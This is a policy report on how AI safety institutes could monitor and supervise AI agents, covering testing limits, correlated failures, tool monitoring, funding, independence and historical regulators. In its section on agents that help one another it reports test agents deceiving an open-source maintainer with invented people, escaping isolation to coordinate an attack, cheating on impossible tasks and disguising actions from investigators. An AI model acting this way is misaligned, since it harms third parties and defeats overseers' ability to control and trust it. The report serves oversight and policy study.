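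The failure rate that testers can rule out falls only in proportion to the number of runs. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, and even then an agent that does a million runs a day could fail 100 times a day. Repeating a simple web-page test that often might cost little, but repeating a long one would be expensive. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra in the UK institute's Zero Energy test, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, or half the US center's annual budget. Deployment would supply a million runs in a single day, but somebody would have to notice and record the failures.

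The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Testers who try the same hidden sentence 300 times learn a lot about that sentence but much less about the next one an attacker will try.

### Failures that arrive together

Suppose 1,000 businesses each run one agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the agents fail independently, ten fail on an average day, and more than 20 fail on the same day only about once every two years.

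But the agents might all share a fault that appears only one day in a hundred, for example when a popular website contains a hidden instruction. Then none of them fails on 99 days and all 1,000 fail on the other, which still averages ten failures a day. A laboratory that tested one of the agents would measure the same 1% failure rate in either case. To tell the two situations apart, officials would need to know what the agents have in common.

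Failures among real agents are probably partly correlated. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The agents differ in their tools and permissions, so one bad model update might not make them all fail. But it could reach every agent built on that model, as Stein points out in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study from the UK institute. Stein gives the example of a bank run in which financial agents all withdraw money at once, but adds that such dangers are mostly theoretical so far.

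Reliance on a few models also makes testing easier, according to Staufer and colleagues, because evaluators can concentrate on those models. A good test of a shared model is useful for many products, although it will not cover the tools and permissions that each company adds.

### Agents that help one another

The UK institute often tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks like Zero Energy. On one of them, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a 32-step attack much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need, according to the New York Times report in The Indian Express. The institute normally treats each run on a range as a separate test of one agent, but in July 2026 some of the agents did not stay separate.

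The institute (AISI) was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst of them, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

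One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. The 122 runs were therefore not independent, so dividing failures by runs would not give a reliable failure rate. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It also warned that it had seen only a few events under unusual conditions, and that mistakes in some task instructions had led agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits.

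METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a much larger case, the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the group useful information. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

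METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A test of one agent in a sealed environment measures what that agent does by itself, but shows little about how it will respond when another agent asks for help. Evaluators can also test groups of agents, but they have to decide in advance how many to include and how the agents may communicate, whereas OpenAI's agents used a channel nobody had intended for them.

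Agents in ordinary use may never behave like this. Many of the agents in the OpenAI tests had impossible tasks, which led them to look for ways to cheat, and they were all working on similar problems at the same time. But if agents in ordinary use did cooperate with agents at another company, a company that examined only its own agents' records might not recognise it.

### Counting the tools that agents use

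The UK institute has come closest to ecosystem monitoring in Stein's study of agent tools. The study uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, which Anthropic released in November 2024. A company can let agents use its service by publishing an MCP server, a small program that offers one or more tools for tasks such as searching for tickets or sending an email. Many of these servers are public, so researchers can count them without any company's permission.

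Stein began with 73,338 possible servers from GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. Removing duplicates and entries that were not servers left 19,388, with 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act, for example by editing files or moving money. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked samples of the labels and agreed with 81% of them. Stein used monthly download figures, available for 3,854 of the servers, as a rough measure of use.

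Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers that let agents make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. The institute developed this monitoring with the Bank of England, which wants to know how agents might affect the financial system. Tracking public tools can also help predict what companies will soon offer to everyone. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own.

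But a download shows only that somebody installed a server. An agent may then use it thousands of times or never. The figures also leave out companies' private tools, and many tools that run on a company's own servers and need no download. Stein thinks the figures may mainly show what developers are trying out. They are good evidence that agents are gaining more ways to act, but much weaker evidence of how often agents use them.

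The method may also become less useful. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. An agent with a browser can read the news, book a flight or delete a customer's account, so it is harder to tell what it does from its list of tools. AI coding agents are also helping to write more of the tools. The share of new servers showing signs of their help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If agents begin to make their own tools as needed, there may be no public record of them to count.

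For finance, Stein suggests tracking agents' share of transactions, whether agents concentrate in certain markets or hours, and whether they tend to act alike at the same time. Officials would learn much more about shared failures from these measures than from a count of tools. Banks and payment companies would have to supply most of the data, and they would first have to distinguish agents' payments from people's.

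### Identifiers and activity logs

A website or bank often cannot tell that its visitor is an agent. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found that only seven had published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. For 21 agents, they found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI system.

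Researchers have proposed giving agents IDs, a little like number plates. If a bank recorded the agent's ID with each payment, an investigator could trace a suspicious payment to a particular agent and the company responsible for it. Honest companies would probably use the IDs if they were cheap. Criminals would leave them off or copy somebody else's, so a bank would need a way to verify each ID and a rule for agents without one. An ID that stayed the same everywhere could also help companies track the agent's user.

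Officials would need activity logs to find out what an agent did before and after the payment. Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of their actions and reasoning. Another 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. The survey relied on public information, so some developers may keep more detailed logs than they disclose.

Even a company's own list of its agents may be incomplete. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) is about finding agents that staff run on company computers without approval. A running agent often appears as a group of programs, including the agent itself, its MCP servers and a browser it controls. Settings files can show that an agent is installed even when it is not running, but attackers can alter those files. If the law required companies to register their agents, the register would therefore be incomplete even if every company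 answered honestly.

NIST's work on agents could eventually make agents' records easier to compare. In February 2026 the US center launched NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which covers voluntary guidelines, open protocols, research on verifying agents' identities, and security evaluations. By October, *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) listed only two results from NIST, a request for public comments on agent security and a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization. The center has also produced a classification of agent tools, which Stein adapted for the British study. Common formats for IDs and logs would save a future supervisor a lot of work, but NIST cannot make companies adopt them or hand over their records.

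### The data that institutes cannot get

| Data | Who has it | Nearest public substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents use which version of a model, and with which tools | Developers and platforms | Surveys of companies' published documents |
| What agents do with their tools | Platforms and tool suppliers | Download figures |
| Exchanges between different companies' agents | Each company, for its own side | None |
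| Agents that companies use internally | Those companies, sometimes incompletely | None |
| Incidents and near misses | Developers, platforms and users | News reports and voluntary disclosures |

A cooperative company may give an institute a sample of this data, but monitoring requires the same records regularly from every important company, including those that would rather not take part. An institute would therefore need a legal power to obtain logs.

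Public sources are a poor substitute. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. When they then gave the developers four weeks to correct the results, only four developers sent substantial comments. Companies might answer a government body more readily than a group of academics, but officials running a voluntary survey would probably still learn the least about the companies they had most reason to worry about.

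Officials would also have to match records from the model's developer, the platform provider and the business that uses the agent, since each sees only part of what happened. When a business builds an agent on HubSpot's Breeze platform, for example, HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model.

### The skills that institutes lack

Besides testers, the institutes would need many more people with four other kinds of skill.

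**Data engineering.** Somebody has to collect logs in different formats, match records of the same event, remove personal details and keep the result secure. This was hard even with data from one company. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing. They first worked with about 285 transcripts, later received a broader set of 1,196, and substantially revised their report. A supervisor receiving logs from 50 platforms would face problems like these every day.

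**Network analysis.** Analysts would map which agents share models, tools and customers, and estimate how far a fault could spread. Central banks do similar work when they study which banks have lent to one another. A team that studied agents one at a time would miss the shared fault in the second calculation, however well it tested them.

**Incident investigation.** METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. AI agents did much of the reading and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents under investigation had deliberately disguised, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique.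 Investigators therefore cannot assume a log is accurate just because it comes straight from the company's computers.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The investigators also could not run the main model involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller inquiries to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check the remedies. These inquiries could take weeks or months, and a supervisor would need a permanent team for them because incidents may happen while testers are busy with other work.

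**Inspection of firms.** Inspectors find out whether a company follows its own procedures, who can overrule its safety staff, and how quickly it notices trouble. They would have had many such questions about the UK institute's July incident. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice unusual traffic until the 28th because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It stopped them within an hour of the alert. Despite its testing expertise, the institute had made an ordinary management mistake. It admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough whether open internet access was still an acceptable risk.

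Inspectors would also check whether somebody can stop an agent quickly. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, and some business platforms could not stop one of a customer's agents without stopping them all. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells software for managing digital identities, wants kill switches considered for Britain's cyber bill, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An inspector could ask a platform to demonstrate its kill switch instead of accepting a written assurance that one exists.

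### Are good testers the scarcer resource?

Some would instead conclude from this list that the institutes should stay focused on testing. Governments already employ data engineers, financial inspectors and accident investigators, but few people who can find out what a frontier model can do. The Indian Express notes that many governments lack the technical understanding to police AI. Even the UK institute, one of the largest, had only about 100 employees in May 2026. If it moved its best testers to cleaning up data from payment companies, the government would lose testing capacity it could not easily replace.

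Expertise in evaluation also helps with the other jobs. METR's investigators could understand the transcripts partly because they study agents' behaviour professionally. In one case, the AI agent helping them described a malicious code change without making clear that the change was deceptive. An inspector who did not know that AI analysts make such mistakes might have accepted the description. The Bank of England's work with the UK institute is another example, since it combines the bank's understanding of payments with the institute's understanding of agents.

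However, scarce expertise is not much use without data. METR's investigators worked from a smaller set of transcripts for two visits, and understood the incident much better once OpenAI supplied the rest. Even excellent testers may spend months on a failure that hardly ever happens if they never see how people use agents. The institutes should probably protect their testing teams, add a small group of data engineers and investigators, and borrow inspectors from existing regulators.

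Monitoring could sensibly start with payments, because financial authorities already oversee many of the companies that hold payment records. If those records showed hundreds of agents sending money to the same unfamiliar account in one evening, the institute's testers could try to reproduce the fault and find out whether it lay in a shared model, a shared tool or the customers' own settings.

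## Independence, staff and money

Finding a fault shared by widely used agents would achieve little if a minister could keep it secret, or if the company responsible could persuade the institute to drop the matter. A supervisor therefore needs independence from both ministers and developers. Measures that make it more independent of one group can make it less independent of the other. A levy on companies, for example, makes a supervisor less dependent on ministers for money but more dependent on the companies.

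### Independence from ministers

The US center lost two directors in about four months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its head in April 2026, but the White House forced him out after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and he was still doing both jobs in November.

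Congress probably cannot stop a president from dismissing the head of an American regulator, but it could require the president to explain the dismissal and name a successor by a deadline. Britain has also left its institute without a permanent head for long periods. An interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ took over in September 2025 and was still in charge in May 2026.

The White House also controls what the center publishes. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the center to stop issuing model assessments while the administration carried out Trump's executive order on frontier models. White House officials were also responsible for removing the center's May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. The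 administration finished the order's testing framework by 1 August, but the center was still not publishing in November, so work on the order cannot explain the whole halt. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August.

Politicians can also influence a testing body by telling it what to publish. The president's AI Action Plan directed the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced one of these evaluations in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* with the words "American AI dominates". The tests look substantial. They covered seven models on 19 benchmarks, and agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models. But a reader who sees only the failures of foreign models cannot judge how safe American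 models are.

A statute could require the institute to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days, leaving out details that would help attackers. A minister who wanted a longer delay would have to tell the legislature. This would protect genuine secrets but make it harder to hide an embarrassing result indefinitely.

#### The move towards the White House

In October the administration changed whom some of the center's staff work for. Reuters reported on 12 October that three senior officials were to move to the White House under a plan that would have them report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November two former officials told the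 Associated Press, in the story published by ABC News, that the administration had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement may leave no record of instructions, so Congress could struggle to learn who asked for a change to a test report.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible because the UK institute has probably gained influence from its own move to the Cabinet Office. Kratsios told lawmakers early in 2026 that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

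The center's record since Lutnick's invitation mostly supports the critics. It has stopped publishing and lost its second director, and it had little apparent influence on the June decision about Anthropic's models. A national security memo that month named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the center. The center's yearly allocation was still $10 million in November, though the informal reporting line was too new by then to have brought much benefit. None of this shows that anybody has changed a test result.

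#### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is a task force that coordinates federal AI policy. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes its reported charter and names Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton as chair, with three vice chairs including FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael. None of the people it names comes from the center. The leaders have 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the Force will consult groups including AI companies, consumers and religious organisations.

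The Force will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches to the government. It can recommend such a requirement, but only Congress could create a lasting one. Because the Force has no statute of its own, its influence over companies depends on the existing powers of its members' agencies, such as the FTC. Representative Lori Trahan criticised it for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress.

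Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a matter of national security. He thinks this favours secrecy and gives less priority to consumer protection and privacy. An agent that leaks invoices is mainly a consumer problem, so the Force might pay it little attention. The Force could help the center by taking its test results to the president, or it could make policy without them.

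### Independence from developers

Many of the people best qualified to run an institute have worked for a developer or invested in one. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The sale cost him a large gain, since Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026, according to The Indian Express. A supervisor should require such sales, but some good candidates would then refuse the job. The United States reduces the financial loss by letting some federal officials defer capital gains tax when they must sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest.

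Pay creates a similar difficulty for staff below the senior leaders. At the UK institute they can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Some describe the job as a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Staff who hope to join an AI company later may hesitate to accuse it of hiding a fault.

Banning recruits from the industry would be a mistake. Paul Christiano, the US center's head of AI safety, used to lead work on alignment at OpenAI, and few career officials have comparable experience. A supervisor could instead keep new staff away from cases involving their former employer for two years, and make departing staff wait six months before joining a company they had supervised. It would probably have to pay them while they waited. If 20 people on £145,000 left each year, six months' pay would cost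 £1.45 million a year.

Developers also control much of what testers need. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation firms but can limit those firms' access or stop using them. METR's investigators relied on OpenAI's computing to study OpenAI's agents. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, relies on companies on a much larger scale. Its industry partners have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A supervisor should not have to rely on a company for the computing it needs to investigate that company, though such an arrangement may suit a research programme.

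It is also awkward for a supervisor to buy computing from suppliers it doesn't oversee, because Microsoft and Google sell both cloud services and AI agents. The supervisor could spread its work across several suppliers or use a government supercomputer. It would need a right to publish its findings after giving the company a few days to point out factual errors. Otherwise, the company could offer access to its next model in return for changes to the text.

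OpenAI has argued publicly for giving the US center more resources and responsibilities. It may value competent testing, or it may prefer testers it knows to security officials who might delay its launches. In either case, a center that relies on a company's political support has a reason not to anger that company.

### What the institutes have to spend

Congress gives the US center about $10 million a year. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems. Unless Congress increases its annual funding, the center's budget will fall when the loan runs out. Representative Jay Obernolte has said the center probably needs close to $100 million a year.

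The UK institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to an opinion piece in Mint, or about $88 million at the exchange rate in The Indian Express. That is nearly nine times the American grant, but just under six times the American total that includes the loan, which is why published comparisons differ.

Larger figures for the UK institute cover more than one year. Mint reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025, which would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year. The Indian Express reports total funding of £360 million, which probably includes money from before that award. Multi-year funding lets the institute plan further ahead than its American counterpart.

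The UK institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. Transformer says this is more than three times the US center's staff, which would put the center at about 30. Even if all 100 UK employees earned £145,000, salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the institute's budget. Much of the rest presumably pays for computing and outside research.

The UK institute's extra money seems to produce results. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. But the center may have found flaws that the companies did not publish, especially in classified tests.

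Most existing supervisors are larger than the AI safety and security institutes. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, had roughly 1,400 staff in the mid-2020s, about one for each firm it supervised. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had around 500 people working on online safety and more than 100,000 services to oversee. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on research and industrial policy. A supervisor of AI agents would resemble the Prudential Regulation Authority in its dealings with a few large developers and Ofcom in its dealings with everyone else.

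### How many people a small supervisor would need

The table gives a rough estimate of the staff of a supervisor that started with five frontier developers and the 20 largest agent platforms. The team for each developer is smaller than the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks because the table counts shared testers, data specialists and lawyers separately.

| Work | Assumption | Low | High |
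|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising developers | 5 firms, with 6 to 12 people each | 30 | 60 |
| Supervising platforms | 20 firms, with 1 or 2 people each | 20 | 40 |
| Testing | One laboratory for all 25 firms | 25 | 40 |
| Data and monitoring | Regular records from all 25 firms | 10 | 20 |
| Incident investigation | One or two inquiries at a time | 8 | 15 |
| Legal work | Orders, penalties and appeals | 10 | 20 |
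| Management, security and administration | One for every five people above | 21 | 39 |
| **Total** | | **124** | **234** |

At £150,000 a person for pay, pensions and offices, staff would cost about £19 million to £35 million a year. Computing and outside experts would add £10 million to £20 million, bringing the total to £29 million to £55 million. That is less than the UK institute's current budget, but roughly four to seven times the US center's annual grant. An institute that already had a testing laboratory could spend less, as long as its testers did not have to give up their current work.

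The number of platforms affects the estimate most. With 200 platforms and one person per platform, even the low total would rise to about 340 staff, so the smaller platforms would need lighter supervision. Recruitment might still be slow, since the supervisor and the institute would compete for the same few testers.

### Annual grants or a levy

An annual grant lets elected politicians decide how much to spend on supervision, but it also lets them weaken a supervisor without changing its statute. In late November 2026 the US Energy Department was still funded at the previous year's level, under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A supervisor in that position would struggle to guarantee jobs for the following spring.

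Britain charges financial firms for the work of the Prudential Regulation Authority. It is moving Ofcom's online safety work to a similar system, with fees from companies that earn at least £250 million a year worldwide from the services Ofcom regulates. A levy like this makes the industry pay for the oversight it requires and can exempt small companies. If the 25 firms in the example split the higher estimate of £55 million equally, each would pay £2.2 million. A charge based on revenue would be fairer to the smaller firms among them.

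With so few companies paying, though, one might provide a large part of the supervisor's budget, and its threat to leave the country would also put the supervisor's income at risk. Parliament or Congress could reduce this risk by setting the funding formula in law and promising to cover any shortfall. Fines should go to the treasury, so that the supervisor has no financial reason to impose them.

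The formula also needs a sound legal basis. In 2025 an EU court annulled the supervisory fees that the European Commission had charged Meta and TikTok under its law on large online platforms, because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set the calculation method. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected the mistake.

A new supervisor would need a grant at first, since it would have to hire people before it could identify the companies and charge them a levy. After that, the levy could pay for supervision, while the government continued to fund research that benefits everyone. Even a secure income would not protect a supervisor from a head who opposed its work. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it does not need an annual grant. In February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had just appointed,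 told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

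## Testing and advisory bodies that became regulators

Governments have turned testing and advisory bodies into regulators before, though it sometimes took decades. The US Bureau of Chemistry and Bureau of Mines began as research bodies, and Congress later gave them powers over the industries they studied. In Britain, one voluntary body reviewed new medicines and another licensed fertility clinics and embryo research, until Parliament wrote both kinds of oversight into law.

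### The US Bureau of Chemistry

The bureau began in 1862 as a single chemist in the Department of Agriculture. By 1867 it was investigating adulteration, which means bulking out or disguising products with cheap or harmful ingredients, according to Swann's *FDA's Origin*. It could publish its findings but could not stop anyone from selling adulterated products. Its head asked for a federal law in 1879, and his successor, Harvey Wiley, campaigned for one for more than 20 years. In 1902 Wiley began feeding volunteers measured doses of preservatives such as borax and formaldehyde to see whether they fell ill, and newspapers made the volunteers famous as the "poison squad".

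Industry was divided over federal regulation. Food companies that sold across state lines wanted one federal law in place of many state ones, and distillers of straight whiskey hoped labelling rules would hurt cheaper blends. Makers of patent medicines, which often contained undisclosed alcohol or opium, thought regulation would ruin them. According to FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*, nearly 100 food and drug bills had come before Congress since 1879. Congress finally passed the 1906 act after magazines exposed the patent medicine trade in 1905 and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meat plants.

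*The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2004) compared two Senate votes to test the effect of this publicity. In March 1903, 32% of senators voted to consider a similar bill, and those from states with large patent medicine industries were significantly less likely to support it. In February 1906, 71% voted for the bill that became law, and the industry's influence was no longer statistically significant. The timing is consistent with an effect of the press, but two votes cannot separate that effect from everything else that changed over the three years, including President Theodore Roosevelt's support for the bill.

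The U.S. Congress' *Pure food act* (1906) took effect on 1 January 1907. Under the act, chemists at the Bureau of Chemistry examined samples of food and drugs. If a sample failed, the Secretary of Agriculture gave the company a hearing and then sent the analysis to a federal prosecutor, who had to bring a case. The courts imposed any penalties. Officials could also turn away bad imports at the border.

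These powers fell well short of supervision. Drug companies did not have to prove a new product was safe before selling it until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. The 1938 law also gave officials specific authority to inspect factories. Until then, Law and Libecap found, enforcement succeeded only where companies also gained from the bureau's technical advice. Patent medicines, which had caused much of the original outrage, largely escaped enforcement. From 1912 the government had to prove that the seller of a false cure intended to defraud people. The bureau's skill in chemistry was little help in proving intent, and a seller could defend himself by claiming to believe in the cure.

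In 1927 Congress split the bureau. Its agricultural research moved elsewhere in the department, partly to secure better funding, according to *The Story of the Laws Behind the Labels* (Janssen, 1981). Wiley, who had resigned in 1912, complained in *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law* that Congress had abolished the bureau through a spending bill. The enforcement side, which kept its own chemists, became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), taking that name in 1930. Walter Campbell, one of the first 28 inspectors in 1907, stayed on as its leader and ran enforcement for 37 years. In 1940 the FDA left the Department of Agriculture because the interests of food producers kept clashing with those of consumers.

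### The US Bureau of Mines

In the decade before 1910, coal mining killed more than 2,000 Americans a year. Congress responded by creating a bureau in the Interior Department to study the causes, and let it take over staff who were already investigating explosions at the Geological Survey. But the law expressly denied the bureau's staff any authority to inspect or supervise mines (U.S. Congress, 1910). *Mine Safety Act of 1910*, published by the Cry Wolf Project, a campaigning history project, reports that the industry's advocates had proposed a research body that would only make recommendations to mine operators. A later House committee report, *House Report No. 91-563*, called the lack of authority a "glaring but deliberate omission".

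The bureau's engineers soon worked out what caused most explosions and how to prevent them, and they told the companies, according to *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*. But disasters continued. The bureau needed an owner's permission to enter a mine and could not publicise what it found there, as a House committee complained in a 1941 report quoted by MSHA, the mine safety agency that now does the bureau's enforcement work. The US center works under similar limits today, and the AI Security and Innovation Act would deny the center regulatory authority, much as the 1910 law denied it to the bureau.

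Major mine disasters killed 277 people in 1940, including 91 at Bartley, West Virginia, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines*. In spring 1941, Congress passed a bill, pending for two years, that let inspectors enter coal mines and publish their findings but not order repairs. Harrington (1946), in *Federal Coal Mine Inspection*, credited the law with a material fall in the rate of fatal accidents. If he was right, access and publicity can reduce fatal accidents even when inspectors cannot order repairs. But the United States also entered the Second World War in 1941, so other changes in mining may explain part of the fall.

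The bureau gained more powers after another disaster, an explosion at the Orient No. 2 mine in Illinois on 21 December 1951. In July 1952 Congress let it order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. Companies faced penalties for ignoring such an order or keeping inspectors out, but not for breaking the safety standards. The law also exempted surface mines and any mine with fewer than 15 employees, according to MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*. Congress extended the law to small underground mines in 1966 and introduced fines for all violations in 1969, 59 years after it had founded the bureau.

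In 1973 the Interior Secretary moved mine safety enforcement from the U.S. Bureau of Mines to a new agency, because the bureau was also responsible for developing the country's mineral resources. A 1977 law moved that agency's work to the Labor Department, while mine safety research stayed with the bureau.

### Britain's Committee on Safety of Drugs

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, came off the British market in December 1961. At the time, a manufacturer could sell a new drug without satisfying any independent body that it was safe. Writing a comprehensive law would take years, so in April 1963 ministers agreed to appoint an expert committee that would rely on manufacturers' voluntary cooperation. The committee advised on whether a company had tested a drug enough to try it on patients, and then on whether the results of those trials justified general use. It also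 collected reports of side effects.

The pharmaceutical industry promised to cooperate. Two members of the group that proposed the committee dissented, arguing that a voluntary scheme would not meet the need. The government, which was already preparing legislation, replied that the scheme would work and that safety should not wait for a new law (Hansard, 1963). The committee did not normally name the drugs that companies submitted to it (Hansard, 1972). This confidentiality probably made companies more willing to take part, but it meant outsiders could not tell which products the committee had reviewed.

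The Labour government elected in 1964 set up an inquiry into the industry, which reported in 1967. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and under it a new Committee on Safety of Medicines took over in 1970. The committee still only gave advice, and ministers were the licensing authority (Department of Health, 1998).

The voluntary scheme had not obviously failed. In 1970 a columnist in The Spectator called it "a roaring success" and mocked the bureaucracy that was replacing it, and Hartley and Maynard (1982) were still discussing a return to voluntary approval. Of the four histories, this one most supports keeping AI testing voluntary. But the committee worked in unusually favourable conditions. People still remembered thalidomide, and companies knew that a law was coming, so a firm that refused to cooperate could expect stricter treatment later.

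### Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority

The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Britain in 1978. In 1984 an official inquiry under Mary Warnock recommended that a statutory authority license both fertility treatment and research on human embryos. In March 1985 the Medical Research Council, which funds research with public money, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up an interim voluntary authority, whose licences had no legal force. According to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, members usually visited a clinic or laboratory that applied before the authority decided whether to grant a licence.

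Researchers had a strong reason to accept this oversight, because Parliament might otherwise ban their work. Enoch Powell, an MP, had introduced a bill to make embryo research a crime. It moved through the Commons in February 1985, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here*, but did not become law. In 1987 the government published plans that offered Parliament a choice between licensed research and what amounted to a ban. Earlier votes suggested that four in five MPs opposed the research, according to The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo*.

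Parliament chose licensing in an Act of November 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began work on 1 August 1991. It could enforce the conditions of its licences, and the Act provided for fines and up to ten years in prison, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*. Public unease about the technology and scientists' fear of something worse were enough to bring about the law without a disaster.

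AI developers might see a licence the same way if a ban looked likely. Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence is the nearest British equivalent of Powell's, but it has not attracted comparable support in Parliament.

### How the conversions compare

| | Bureau of Chemistry | Bureau of Mines | Committee on Safety of Drugs | Voluntary Licensing Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for powers | Press exposés | Mine disasters | Thalidomide | Public unease and a threatened ban |
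| Years to powers | 39 (1867–1906) | 31 to entry, 42 to orders | 5 to the Act, 7 to the new committee | 5 to the Act, 6 to the new authority |
| First powers | Analyses for prosecutors, refusal of imports | Entry and inspection | Licensing by ministers | Licensing by the new authority |
| Continuity | Same bureau, with one head of enforcement for 37 years | Same bureau until 1973 | New committee, but one series of files covers both | New public body |
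| Industry's attitude | Divided | Its advocates wanted a research body | Cooperative | Researchers accepted regulation |
| Later separation | Research left in 1927 | Enforcement left in 1973 | Experts advised and ministers decided from the start | New authority was separate from the research funder |

The British bodies got their statutes much sooner, probably because both were stopgaps. Ministers were already reviewing drug law when they appointed the drugs committee, and Warnock had recommended a statutory authority before the voluntary one existed. By contrast, the government promised the UK institute a statute only after founding it.

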